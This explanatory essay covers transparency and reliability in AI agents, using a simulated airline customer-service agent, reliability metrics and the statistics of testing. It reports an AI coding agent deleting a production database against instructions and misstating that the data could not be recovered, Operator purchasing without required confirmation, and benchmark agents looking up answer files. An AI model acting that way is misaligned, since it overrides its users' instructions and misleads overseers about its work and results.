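# Black-box AI agents: the case for transparency and for planning ahead for many deployment situations

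## What a black-box agent is and why people object to it

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools to take actions, such as editing files, sending messages or issuing refunds. Most capable agents run on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted in training and hardly at all from instructions written by a programmer. A developer can print every one of those numbers and still not know why the agent did what it did. Engineers call such a system a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs, but its workings are hidden or too complex to follow. Transparency is the degree to which people can find out how a system works and why it acted as it did. A number of researchers and engineers have argued that nobody should rely on an AI system where failure would have serious consequences unless it has a good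 deal of transparency.

### Why an agent's mistakes cost more

A chatbot produces text, and a person usually decides whether to act on it. If the chatbot misstates an airline's refund rules, the customer can check the website, ask again or do nothing. An agent acts before anyone has read its output. If it gets the same rules wrong, it cancels the booking, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the passenger tries to check in.

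Airline customer service shows the difference well because *$\tau^2$-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent in detail. Its simulated airline has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent can book, change and cancel trips and handle refunds and compensation. Six of the agent's tools only read the database, and six more change it. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the same airline, names the six that change it: `book_reservation`, `cancel_reservation`, `send_certificate` (which issues a travel voucher) and three for updating the flights, passengers and bags on an existing booking. The agent also has a calculator and a tool that transfers the customer to a human.

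Under a written policy, the agent may cancel a trip only if the passenger has not yet flown any part of it and one of four things holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason. According to the policy, the booking interface "does not check that cancellation rules are met", so the agent has to. If it calls the cancellation tool on an uninsured economy ticket booked last month, the cancellation goes through.

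Under the policy, an agent's mistakes sometimes cannot be corrected, such as booking two seats instead of three or forgetting to ask about insurance. Nobody, including human staff, can change the number of passengers on a booking. Customers also cannot add insurance after booking, remove a checked bag, or recover the balance left on a travel certificate after a purchase.

As a safeguard, the agent must list the details of any change and wait for the customer to say yes before using these tools. This lets the customer catch a wrong date, but it doesn't protect the airline when the customer wants a refund that the rules forbid, since the customer will confirm it.

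### What is hidden, and from whom

If the agent refunds a ticket it should have left alone, the airline may be unable to find out why for any of three reasons, which Jenna Burrell distinguished in a 2016 article on machine learning. The company that trained the model may keep its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and its training data secret. The refunds supervisor may have every file but lack the expertise to read them. Or nobody, including the model's builders, may be able to understand the files. Burrell attributed this last problem to a mismatch between optimisation in a very large number of dimensions and reasoning on a human scale.

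A contract or a law can end secrecy, and training or a clearer display can help the supervisor. None of these does much about complexity, which is why the objection to black-box agents is mostly about complexity. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use the word "opaque" sometimes for a property of the AI system and sometimes for the situation of the humans trying to understand it.

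*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about systems that are opaque even to skilled people. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules the system uses to turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

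For the airline agent, functional transparency would mean knowing the rule it actually follows on cancellations. The written policy is only text that the model receives as input, and the rule the model computes from it may include exceptions that nobody wrote down, such as one for customers who mention a funeral. Even an engineer who knows the training procedure perfectly may not know this rule, because, as Creel notes, a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces.

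Structural transparency would mean understanding how the network's weights produce the rule. In a small network, an engineer can trace the response of each artificial neuron and so predict the result. But Creel observes that even this doesn't make clear how much each neuron contributed or why the network got the answer right.

Run transparency gives the airline its best chance of finding the fault. A log of the conversation shows which tools the agent called and what the database returned. The airline might find that the reservation had the wrong booking date, so the agent applied the right rule to bad data. Creel's examples of faults at this level, which reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal, include cosmic rays that flip bits in balloon-borne telescopes and criminal risk scores that inherit a racial skew from arrest records.

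According to Creel, each kind of transparency can exist without the others. So an airline could keep perfect logs of every refund and still be unable to predict the next one.

### The case for transparency

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the case in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. He presented it as "one common view", which he wanted to state clearly before raising doubts about it, and he made no claim that the field agreed. His version is in prose. Laid out as premises, it runs roughly as follows:

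1. Testing a system from the outside gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, but only some.
2. If people can inspect how the system works, they gain further ways of checking it.
3. The most capable AI methods tend to be among the least transparent.
4. Where failure is costly, reliability matters more than capability.

Therefore developers of safety-critical systems should favour transparent methods, and researchers should put extra effort into making the opaque ones readable.

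Parts of this are much older than 2013. Muehlhauser quotes Margaret Boden, who in 1977 compared AI researchers to the sorcerer's apprentice and asked for programs that are "intelligible and explicit", so that people could keep control of them.

Support for premise 1 comes largely from engineering. In *Robust Learning in Safety-Related Domains*, Nusser (2009) worked on the software that decides when to fire an airbag. He reported that experts in safety-related fields distrust learned models because they often cannot interpret or validate them well enough. High accuracy on the available data does not reassure them, since nobody can prove that the model will do well on every possible combination of inputs. In *Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications*, Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann give a small example of a classifier that performs acceptably on its data but changes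 its decision arbitrarily in a region where there are no data. They could see the fault because they could plot it. With more inputs, such faults become more likely and much harder to find, and a conversation with an airline customer has far too many inputs to plot.

A test also covers only what its designers score. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which includes the same airline task, grades the agent on the final state of the database and on whether the customer received the required facts. A language model judges whether the agent kept to the policy, but that judgement does not count toward the score.

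Nusser's remedy is an example of premise 2 in practice. He built his classifiers out of small models, each restricted to two or three inputs, so that an engineer could draw every one of them and look for odd behaviour between and beyond the data points. Readers of a shorter version of Muehlhauser's post, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, argued over how far this generalises. One gave the example of a sorting program that runs fast on a thousand random lists but very slowly on a rare list that an attacker constructs by studying the code. The reply was that any serious tester would have tried such lists anyway. Another objection was that comments and variable names mislead reviewers by suggesting what a passage of code is for, so that they skip tests they would otherwise have run. That objection has some force against casual reading but much less against a mathematical proof, which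 does not depend on variable names.

Premise 3 was a generalisation about the methods of its day. Muehlhauser counted neural networks as typical black boxes. He considered decision trees and Bayesian networks (graphs of how the probability of one thing depends on others) more readable, and systems of explicit logical rules generally more readable than statistical ones. The airline agent is opaque by this classification, because all four models that Barres and colleagues tested in that role were large language models, which are neural networks. Other researchers dispute that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and transparency.

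Premise 4 is a value judgement from fields like airbag control. Nusser and colleagues define safety-related systems as those whose failure may cause death, serious injury, severe damage to equipment or environmental harm, and where nobody can correct a wrong decision. A refund agent is not in that class, but some of its mistakes are also irreversible, and an agent that serves thousands of customers can repeat one mistake many times before anybody notices. The premise seems to apply with some strength to the agent's tools for cancelling and booking, but hardly at all to its tool for looking up departure times.

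Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also requires that the extra checks add enough reliability to justify the lost capability. One reader of the shorter post doubted this, writing that transparency was only a means to safety and stops helping once a system is complex enough, however clean its design. Designers might do better to aim for results that are easy to check, such as a sorted list, which is easier to check than to produce. For the airline, this could mean a few lines of ordinary code that test the four cancellation conditions before any cancellation goes through. This code would work without any insight into the model, but it would protect only against errors that someone had thought to check for.

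### Muehlhauser's own doubts

MIRI's post ends with three open questions that bear on premises 2 and 3, one of which is about scale. A system of 200 logical rules may be easier to understand than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, but it is far from obvious that the same holds for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. One can at least query a network that large for the probability of some event, while the rule system may offer nothing comparable. Creel's discussion of climate models raises a similar concern. Humans write these models, but over the years programmers add local fixes that have no theoretical motive, until it becomes hard to say what algorithm the whole model carries out. An airline that replaced its neural network with hand-written rules, and then patched them after every complaint, could have a similar problem.

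Muehlhauser also doubted whether these were the right categories. A programmer can express the same probabilistic model of the world as logical rules or as a Bayesian network, so a method's label may be a poor guide to how readable a given system is.

His remaining question is how much transparency depends on the system and how much on the interface people use to view it. He mentions Iran Air Flight 655, which US forces shot down partly because a warship's missile system had an unclear interface. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raise a similar worry, that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. For example, an engineer may be able to work out exactly what happened to a booking from a raw log of tool calls that the refunds supervisor can't understand.

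### Foreseeing the conditions of use

The same post quotes the computer scientist John Fox on a problem that goes beyond transparency. In 1993, Fox considered several safety methods: hazard analysis, formal specification and verification (a mathematical proof that a program does what an exact description requires), rigorous testing, and designs that tolerate faults. All of them, even proof, rely on the design team to predict the circumstances in which the system will run. Fox thought this unrealistic because there are too many possible interactions. He added that every system is open to some degree: users make errors, faults corrupt data, external databases cause trouble and software versions clash. Leveson's *STPA Handbook*, a guide to hazard analysis, starts from the related assumption that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed.

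Suppose the airline did replace its model with a few dozen plain-English rules that anyone can read and that carry out the policy exactly. One rule lets a customer who has not yet flown change cabin by paying the difference, even on a basic economy ticket. Another lets a customer cancel any business-class booking for a refund. With both rules in place, it appears that a customer whose ticket the airline would not otherwise cancel could upgrade to business class, cancel, and get the money back. Each rule is sensible alone, and the agent would execute both correctly. An employee could find the loophole by reading the rules, but only if they thought of a customer upgrading and then cancelling.

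Other gaps come from situations outside the agent, which inspecting it would not reveal. Suppose a storm leaves a flight marked "delayed" for two days and the airline never formally cancels it. Under the policy, a regular member with an uninsured basic economy ticket bought a month earlier has no right to cancel, switch flights on that ticket or receive compensation. The agent must deny requests that go against the policy, so it would turn away hundreds of stranded people. Somebody has to think of long delays beforehand and decide what should happen, which makes anticipation a second requirement that transparency cannot replace. Once somebody has asked the question, they can work out from readable rules in a minute what the agent would do. With an opaque agent, the airline would have to simulate the storm as a test and hope that the agent behaves the same way in a real one.

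## Why a capable agent can still be unreliable

Simulating a situation such as a storm is useful only if the agent does the same thing each time it meets that situation, and agents often don't. An 80% completion rate on test tasks measures an agent's capability, meaning what it can do when it succeeds. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the agent performs, and how limited the harm is when it fails. Two agents with the same capability score can differ greatly in reliability.

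### Two agents with the same average

Suppose the airline is choosing between two agents. Agent A always succeeds on 80% of the kinds of request customers make and always fails on the other 20%. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every request. An ordinary benchmark gives each task to the agent once and counts the successes, so both agents would average 80%.

The difference appears when the airline repeats a task. For a randomly chosen task, the chance that A succeeds five times in a row is still 0.80, because A either always succeeds at a given task or always fails. For B the chance is $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. Researchers call this measure pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. On pass@5, A again scores 0.80, while B scores $1 - 0.2^5$, or 0.9997.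 So B is more capable, in the sense that it can do every task, but much less reliable.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a related score called outcome consistency. If $p_t$ is the agent's success rate on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, then

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 1, and Agent B scores $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$.

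An agent that consistently fails on the same kinds of request is easier for an airline to deploy than one that may fail on any request. A few trials of each kind would show the airline which requests the first agent can't handle, and it could send those to human staff. Sorting requests this way doesn't help with the second agent, because any of them may go wrong. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves a refund on three attempts out of five and denies the identical request on the other two, which could bring the company legal trouble as well as angry customers.

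A's advantage depends on the airline recognising the bad 20% as they arrive. If the airline misses one kind of question, A will get it wrong for every customer who asks it. B would be the better choice for work where a program can check the result and try again, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Software engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. To calculate it, an engineer must know what counts as a failure, how often each kind of demand will arise (the operational profile) and what the conditions are. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody has settled these things for AI agents, so they offer working measures, each scored from 0 to 1. They group the measures under four headings that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures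 can kill people.

**Consistency** is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. The study measures how much outcomes, cost and time vary between runs. It also compares how often the agent used each type of action, and in what order, on each pair of runs. If the refund agent checks the insurance first on Monday and the booking date first on Tuesday, the result may be correct both times, but an auditor will have more trouble following the agent's steps.

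**Robustness** is whether performance holds up when conditions change. The researchers divide the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions by its normal accuracy:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{normal}}},\ 1\right)$$

One measure of reliability divides an agent's success rate under changed conditions by its success rate under the original ones. The changes tested are tool faults, different formats for the tools and their data, and rephrased requests. An agent that solves 90% of tasks as written and 72% when the customer words them differently scores 0.8. An agent that solves few tasks can still score 1 if it solves equally few under the changed conditions.

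**Predictability** is whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail. After each task the researchers ask it for a confidence from 0 to 100, which they convert to a number $c$ between 0 and 1. Calibration compares these numbers with the success rate. The tasks go into groups of similar confidence, and for group $b$, with $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks, average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ and success rate $\bar{y}_b$,

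$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b|$$

An agent that reports 80% confidence every time and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor decide which refunds to check. A separate score, discrimination, measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing gives about 0.5. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average of $(c_i - y_i)^2$, where $c_i$ is the reported confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The overall result uses it as the measure of predictability.

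A lack of predictability has already cost one airline money. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, with no sign of doubt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling to a family funeral, although the airline's policy didn't allow this. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's statement and ordered it to pay damages.

**Safety**, in this study, has a narrow meaning: how often the agent breaks its rules and how much harm results. Compliance, $S_{\text{comp}}$, is the share of tasks without a violation. For the tasks with one, the researchers weight the worst violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity, and $S_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 minus the average weight. Then

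$$\text{Safety} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average. They treat safety as a separate condition that the agent must meet.

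Even on its own, the safety score can look better than it should. According to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a compliance score of 0.936 and a harm score of 0.40 on airline tasks, which gives a safety score of $1 - 0.064 \times 0.60$, or 0.96. But the agent broke a rule on about one run in 16, and those violations had an average weight of 0.60. Since a medium violation counts only 0.5, at least one must have been in the most severe category.

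### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. One of its two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, is the 2024 predecessor of the simulated airline that Barres and colleagues built. When Sierra, which created τ-bench, first ran 12 models on it, the best agent averaged under 50% across airline and retail tasks.

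Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest. For example, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned set, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights against the policy, so an agent that followed the rules would have failed.

The researchers ran each task five times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where that setting was available. Results still vary at zero because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic and changes in server load. They used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real customers produce. In other runs, they injected timeouts, server errors and similar faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%, or renamed data fields and changed date formats.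 GPT-4o also read the records of each run and judged whether the agent had broken a rule, for example by refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

The table compares an early model with two recent ones on the airline tasks. Its figures come from the GPT-5.5 page and from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

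| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.359 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
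| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Over the two years, accuracy almost quadrupled and calibration and compliance improved a great deal, but outcome consistency hardly changed. Small differences in these scores don't mean much. The airline figures also appear to come from three runs per task, not five, since 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts (three runs of 26 tasks) but no whole number of successes in 130 attempts (five runs). If so, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks and GPT-5.2 on six, so a single task accounts for the gap in their outcome consistency. Scores from so few runs are also too high on average, because an erratic agent will sometimes get the same result every time by luck. Agent B, whose true score is 0.36, would score about 0.57 on average with three runs and 0.49 with five.

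The lack of progress is clearer on GAIA. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists GPT-5.5 at 62.8% accuracy, nearly double GPT-5.2's 33.2%, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. Claude 3 Haiku was only 12.9% accurate, but its consistency was 0.84, the same as the most accurate agent's, because it failed nearly every time. Consistency therefore tends to fall as a model improves from very poor to middling, and comparisons over time should allow for that.

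Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's dashboard, averages results from the two benchmarks. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from about 17% to 71% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.84. Rabanser and colleagues call the reliability gains small. That is fair for GAIA, but the scale exaggerates the contrast with accuracy, because a model that fails consistently, and just as often when a prompt is rephrased, already gets a high reliability score.

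Rephrasing reduced the agents' performance more than broken tools did. Across the 15 agents, the dashboard's scores average 0.86 for rephrasing and 0.97 for tool faults. The researchers find this surprising, but their fault test was mild. According to their pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about a tenth of the injected faults ($0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$) reach the agent, or roughly 2% of tool calls.

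Most recent models also handled rephrasing well on the airline tasks but did worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading does less harm when the agent has only a few valid actions. On the open web, it may lead the agent to run a different search. But they changed one condition at a time, whereas a real customer may word a request oddly in the same conversation in which a tool times out. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) measures repeated success, rephrasing and tool faults together, but on older models such as GPT-4o.

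The final version corrects two problems that make earlier versions of these results less trustworthy. An error in the preprint's formula gave every task with mixed outcomes a consistency of zero. Agents could also open a directory containing a file with the GAIA answers, and in many cases they went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The final version blocks both routes. It has no results for models released after May 2026.

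### How errors compound over many steps

Most tasks consist of many steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result. If an agent gets each step right with probability $q$, independently of the others, and can't correct mistakes, it completes $n$ steps with probability $q^n$. With $q = 0.99$, that is 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. With $q = 0.95$, it is 36% for 20 steps. To complete 80% of 20-step tasks, an agent would have to get 98.9% of its steps right.

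This calculation often underestimates an agent's chance of success because agents can recover from mistakes and faults. The study's fault test is an example. If a task needs 20 tool calls and each has a 20% chance of hitting a fault, an agent that never retries has about a 1% chance of completing all 20. With the three retries described above, each call has a 2.1% chance of failing permanently, and the agent's chance of completing all 20 rises to about 65%. More generally, if an agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes, its chance of getting past a step rises from $q$ to $1 - (1-q)(1-r)$. An agent with $q = 0.95$ that repairs four in five mistakes does as well as one with $q = 0.99$ that repairs none.

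To recover from a mistake, the agent must notice it, and someone must still be able to undo it. If a flight search fails, the agent can search again, but a wrongly cancelled booking or a missing third seat may be permanent. If one step out of 20 is irreversible and the agent gets it right 95% of the time, it can complete at most 95% of such tasks, however well it repairs mistakes in the other 19 steps. The airline should therefore measure the reliability of its booking and cancellation tools separately from that of its lookups.

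Steps are also rarely independent. If the agent misreads the booking date early on, the customer can get the wrong answer even if every later step follows correctly from that date. Small errors can grow, too. In 2023 Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after long ones led it to invent facts, make hostile remarks and, in one case, urge a user to leave his wife. Rabanser and colleagues list the growth of errors over long sessions as an open research problem, and note that existing benchmarks use tasks that last minutes.

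### Two failures in use

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he was frustrated with unrequested changes and invented data, but at the end of the eighth day he was still positive about the agent's ideas and writing. On the ninth day he found that it had deleted a live company database during what he called a "code and action freeze". The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) presents the deletion as Lemkin's claim and adds that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that Replit's chief executive responded to the incident.

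The agent also told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback feature that reverses database changes. A blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, says Replit did recover the data, so the lasting damage may have been smaller than the headlines implied. Still, an agent that was good enough for nine days of work had ignored a plain instruction and then misinformed its user about the consequences.

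The other case involves Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. Rabanser and colleagues cite a February 2025 *Washington Post* article by Geoffrey Fowler, according to whose headline the agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. It was supposed to get the user's confirmation before buying them but didn't. The airline agent depends on the same safeguard, which can fail if the model is responsible for asking. A payment system that can't proceed until the customer presses a button doesn't have this weakness.

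Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have exposed both problems before release. Testers could have reworded the instruction not to delete the database and checked whether the agent still obeyed it, or checked whether Operator ever paid without asking. This is plausible, but the argument was made in hindsight, and nobody has published such a test of either agent as it was then. If either failure was rare, a few runs would probably have missed it.

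### Whether enough capability would make reliability redundant

Someone might object that these problems will disappear as models improve. An agent that completes every task is perfectly consistent, and if it always reports full confidence, it is perfectly calibrated too. High accuracy also guarantees some consistency. The average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the average, so an agent with average accuracy $a$ has an outcome consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$. This minimum is 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%.

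Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument for a perfect agent but reply that current agents are far from perfect. They expect this to remain true because researchers keep replacing benchmarks that have become too easy. The most accurate agent on their dashboard averages 80.0%. At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 (agent B) to 1 (agent A), so the airline can't tell from accuracy alone which of the two it has.

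Their reply seems to concede too much. Even a perfect score on τ-bench would not establish that an agent follows the rules, because the benchmark checks the final state of the database. Rabanser and colleagues themselves describe an agent that skips the identity check because the caller offers a booking reference, then makes the booking change. The result is correct because the caller is the account holder, but a thief who guessed a reference could have got the same service. A perfect score is also weak evidence of how the agent would handle requests and tools that differ from those in the benchmark. At 99% accuracy, the airline would still need to know whether the remaining 1% were misspelt names or cancelled holidays.

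Another objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that users weight or drop the reliability measures to suit the task. How much reliability an agent needs also depends on whether a person checks its output before it takes effect.

The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the researchers tried only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each. The safety scores depend on judgements by GPT-4o, a language model that can make mistakes. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. They also left out deliberate attacks, which an airline that pays refunds should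 expect. An agent can also be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing a goal that its user wouldn't want.

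## How much can be learned by testing an agent from the outside

The airline scores in the reliability study come from 26 tasks, which the researchers ran a few times each. A real airline's agent may handle thousands of conversations a day, so a failure too rare to appear in such a test could still affect many customers. Muehlhauser's first premise was that testing a system from the outside gives only some confidence in it. How much depends mainly on the number of trials and how rare the failures have to be.

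### What a clean record proves

Suppose the airline puts its agent through $n$ test conversations and finds no failures. If the agent fails each conversation with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

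If an airline tests its agent in 300 conversations and sees no failures, it can rule out failure rates above about 1% with about 95% confidence. An agent that fails in 1% of conversations still has a 4.9% chance ($0.99^{300}$) of getting through all 300 without a failure, and it would mishandle about 100 of the next 10,000. The airline's agent may be far better than this, but the airline can't tell from 300 conversations. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, it needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

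For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A safety system that acts only on demand, such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, must then handle about 4,600 demands without failure to support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, and 46,000 to support 1 in 10,000 (Littlewood, 2000, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*).

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence | Failures in 10,000 conversations at this rate |
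|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 0.00001 |

If the agent fails once during the test, the 95% limit rises to about $4.7/n$, and the airline needs about 47,000 conversations to support the claim that 30,000 without a failure would have supported. The airline would probably rather fix the fault. But a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so Littlewood considers it prudent to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free trials since the last repair.

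### When failures must be extremely rare

An airline might tolerate one wrong refund in 10,000 conversations, but an aircraft's flight controls have to meet a much stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. If it fails at a constant rate, its mean time to failure is about $10/10^{-9} = 10^{10}$ hours. Testers running one copy until it failed would wait 1,141,550 years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate. Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

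Repairing faults as they appear makes a program more reliable, but the remaining faults can take too long to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion standard after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, which leaves the ones that seldom cause failures. According to Littlewood, about a third of the faults in a set of large IBM systems each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

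Butler and Finelli did allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a test takes time $R$ per input, the system receives $K$ inputs per unit of time in use, a mission lasts for time $t$, and the permitted failure probability is $P$, the expected wait for the first failure is

$$D \approx \frac{RKt}{P}$$

They set $R$ at a tenth of a second. A flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second then needs the 1.14 million years of testing already mentioned. A system with one input an hour needs 31.7 years, and one with a single input a month needs 16 days. They called these results optimistic because slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and testers need time to check whether the answer was right.

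Agents seem to qualify for the exception up to a point. The airline's agent handles separate conversations, so its developer can run as many copies at once as it can afford. Suppose a simulated conversation takes five minutes and costs ten cents. A test of 30,000 conversations would cost $3,000 and take 104 days on one copy, or two and a half hours on 1,000 copies. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion would require three billion conversations, which would take almost three years on 10,000 copies and cost $300 million. An agent that works for eight hours on each task is much harder to test, because 30,000 trials would take ten days on 1,000 copies.

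Someone must also judge all these conversations, because an automatic check of the final database misses faults such as a skipped identity check. At two minutes each, 30,000 conversations would take a person 1,000 hours to read.

How far the first premise holds therefore depends on the kind of failure. For ordinary refund mistakes, outside testing can give an airline about as much confidence as it is likely to want, but it can't for failures that must almost never happen, such as cancelling every booking on a flight or sending one customer's passport details to another.

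### Whether a model of the system's structure helps

Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could avoid the problem by modelling the system's internal structure. They considered redundant designs, in which several teams write separate versions of a program from the same specification and the versions vote. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, the chance that two or more fail on the same execution is about $3 \times (10^{-6})^2$, or three in a trillion, and engineers can calculate this without running the whole system for a million years.

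But the versions may not fail independently. For a system that executes once a second, the probability of failure over an hour is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but it could be anywhere from zero to about 1% if they don't. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and far more of them failed together than would be expected if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this can happen even when the teams share no mistakes in their methods, because some inputs are harder than others and tend to make every version fail. To measure how often the versions fail together, engineers would have to test the complete system for as long as before.

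An airline that had three language models vote on each refund would face the same difficulty. The models have probably learned from much of the same text, and an ambiguous insurance clause could mislead all three. Voting may well reduce errors, but the airline couldn't calculate by how much from the models' individual error rates.

This result counts against only one version of Muehlhauser's second premise, that inspection gives people further ways of checking a system. A model of how the components combine doesn't reveal whether any of them contains a mistake. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can't settle whether proof or redundancy works better at very low failure rates, so engineers have to choose on other grounds. They did not show that reading a program or proving it correct is useless.

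### What a failure-free period predicts

The $3/n$ limit describes which failure rates are compatible with a clean record. An airline manager may instead want to know the probability that the agent will get through the next month without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini answer this question with Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it in light of the evidence.

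For someone who starts with no opinion, which they represent by treating all failure rates as equally likely, the probability that a system with a clean record of length $t_0$ will run for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If $t = t_0$, this is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. The same formula is a close approximation for separate conversations. After 300 conversations without a failure, the airline's agent has a 50% chance of handling the next 300 without one and about a 3% chance of handling the next 10,000 without one.

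Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is unrealistic to assume an observer starts with no opinion, since an airline, for example, wouldn't test an agent that it expected to fail half the time. They therefore repeat the calculation for an observer who already has some faith in the system. They ask how confident this observer must have been before the test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system has an even chance of running for a million. In their most favourable example, the observer must already have put that chance at about 46%, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

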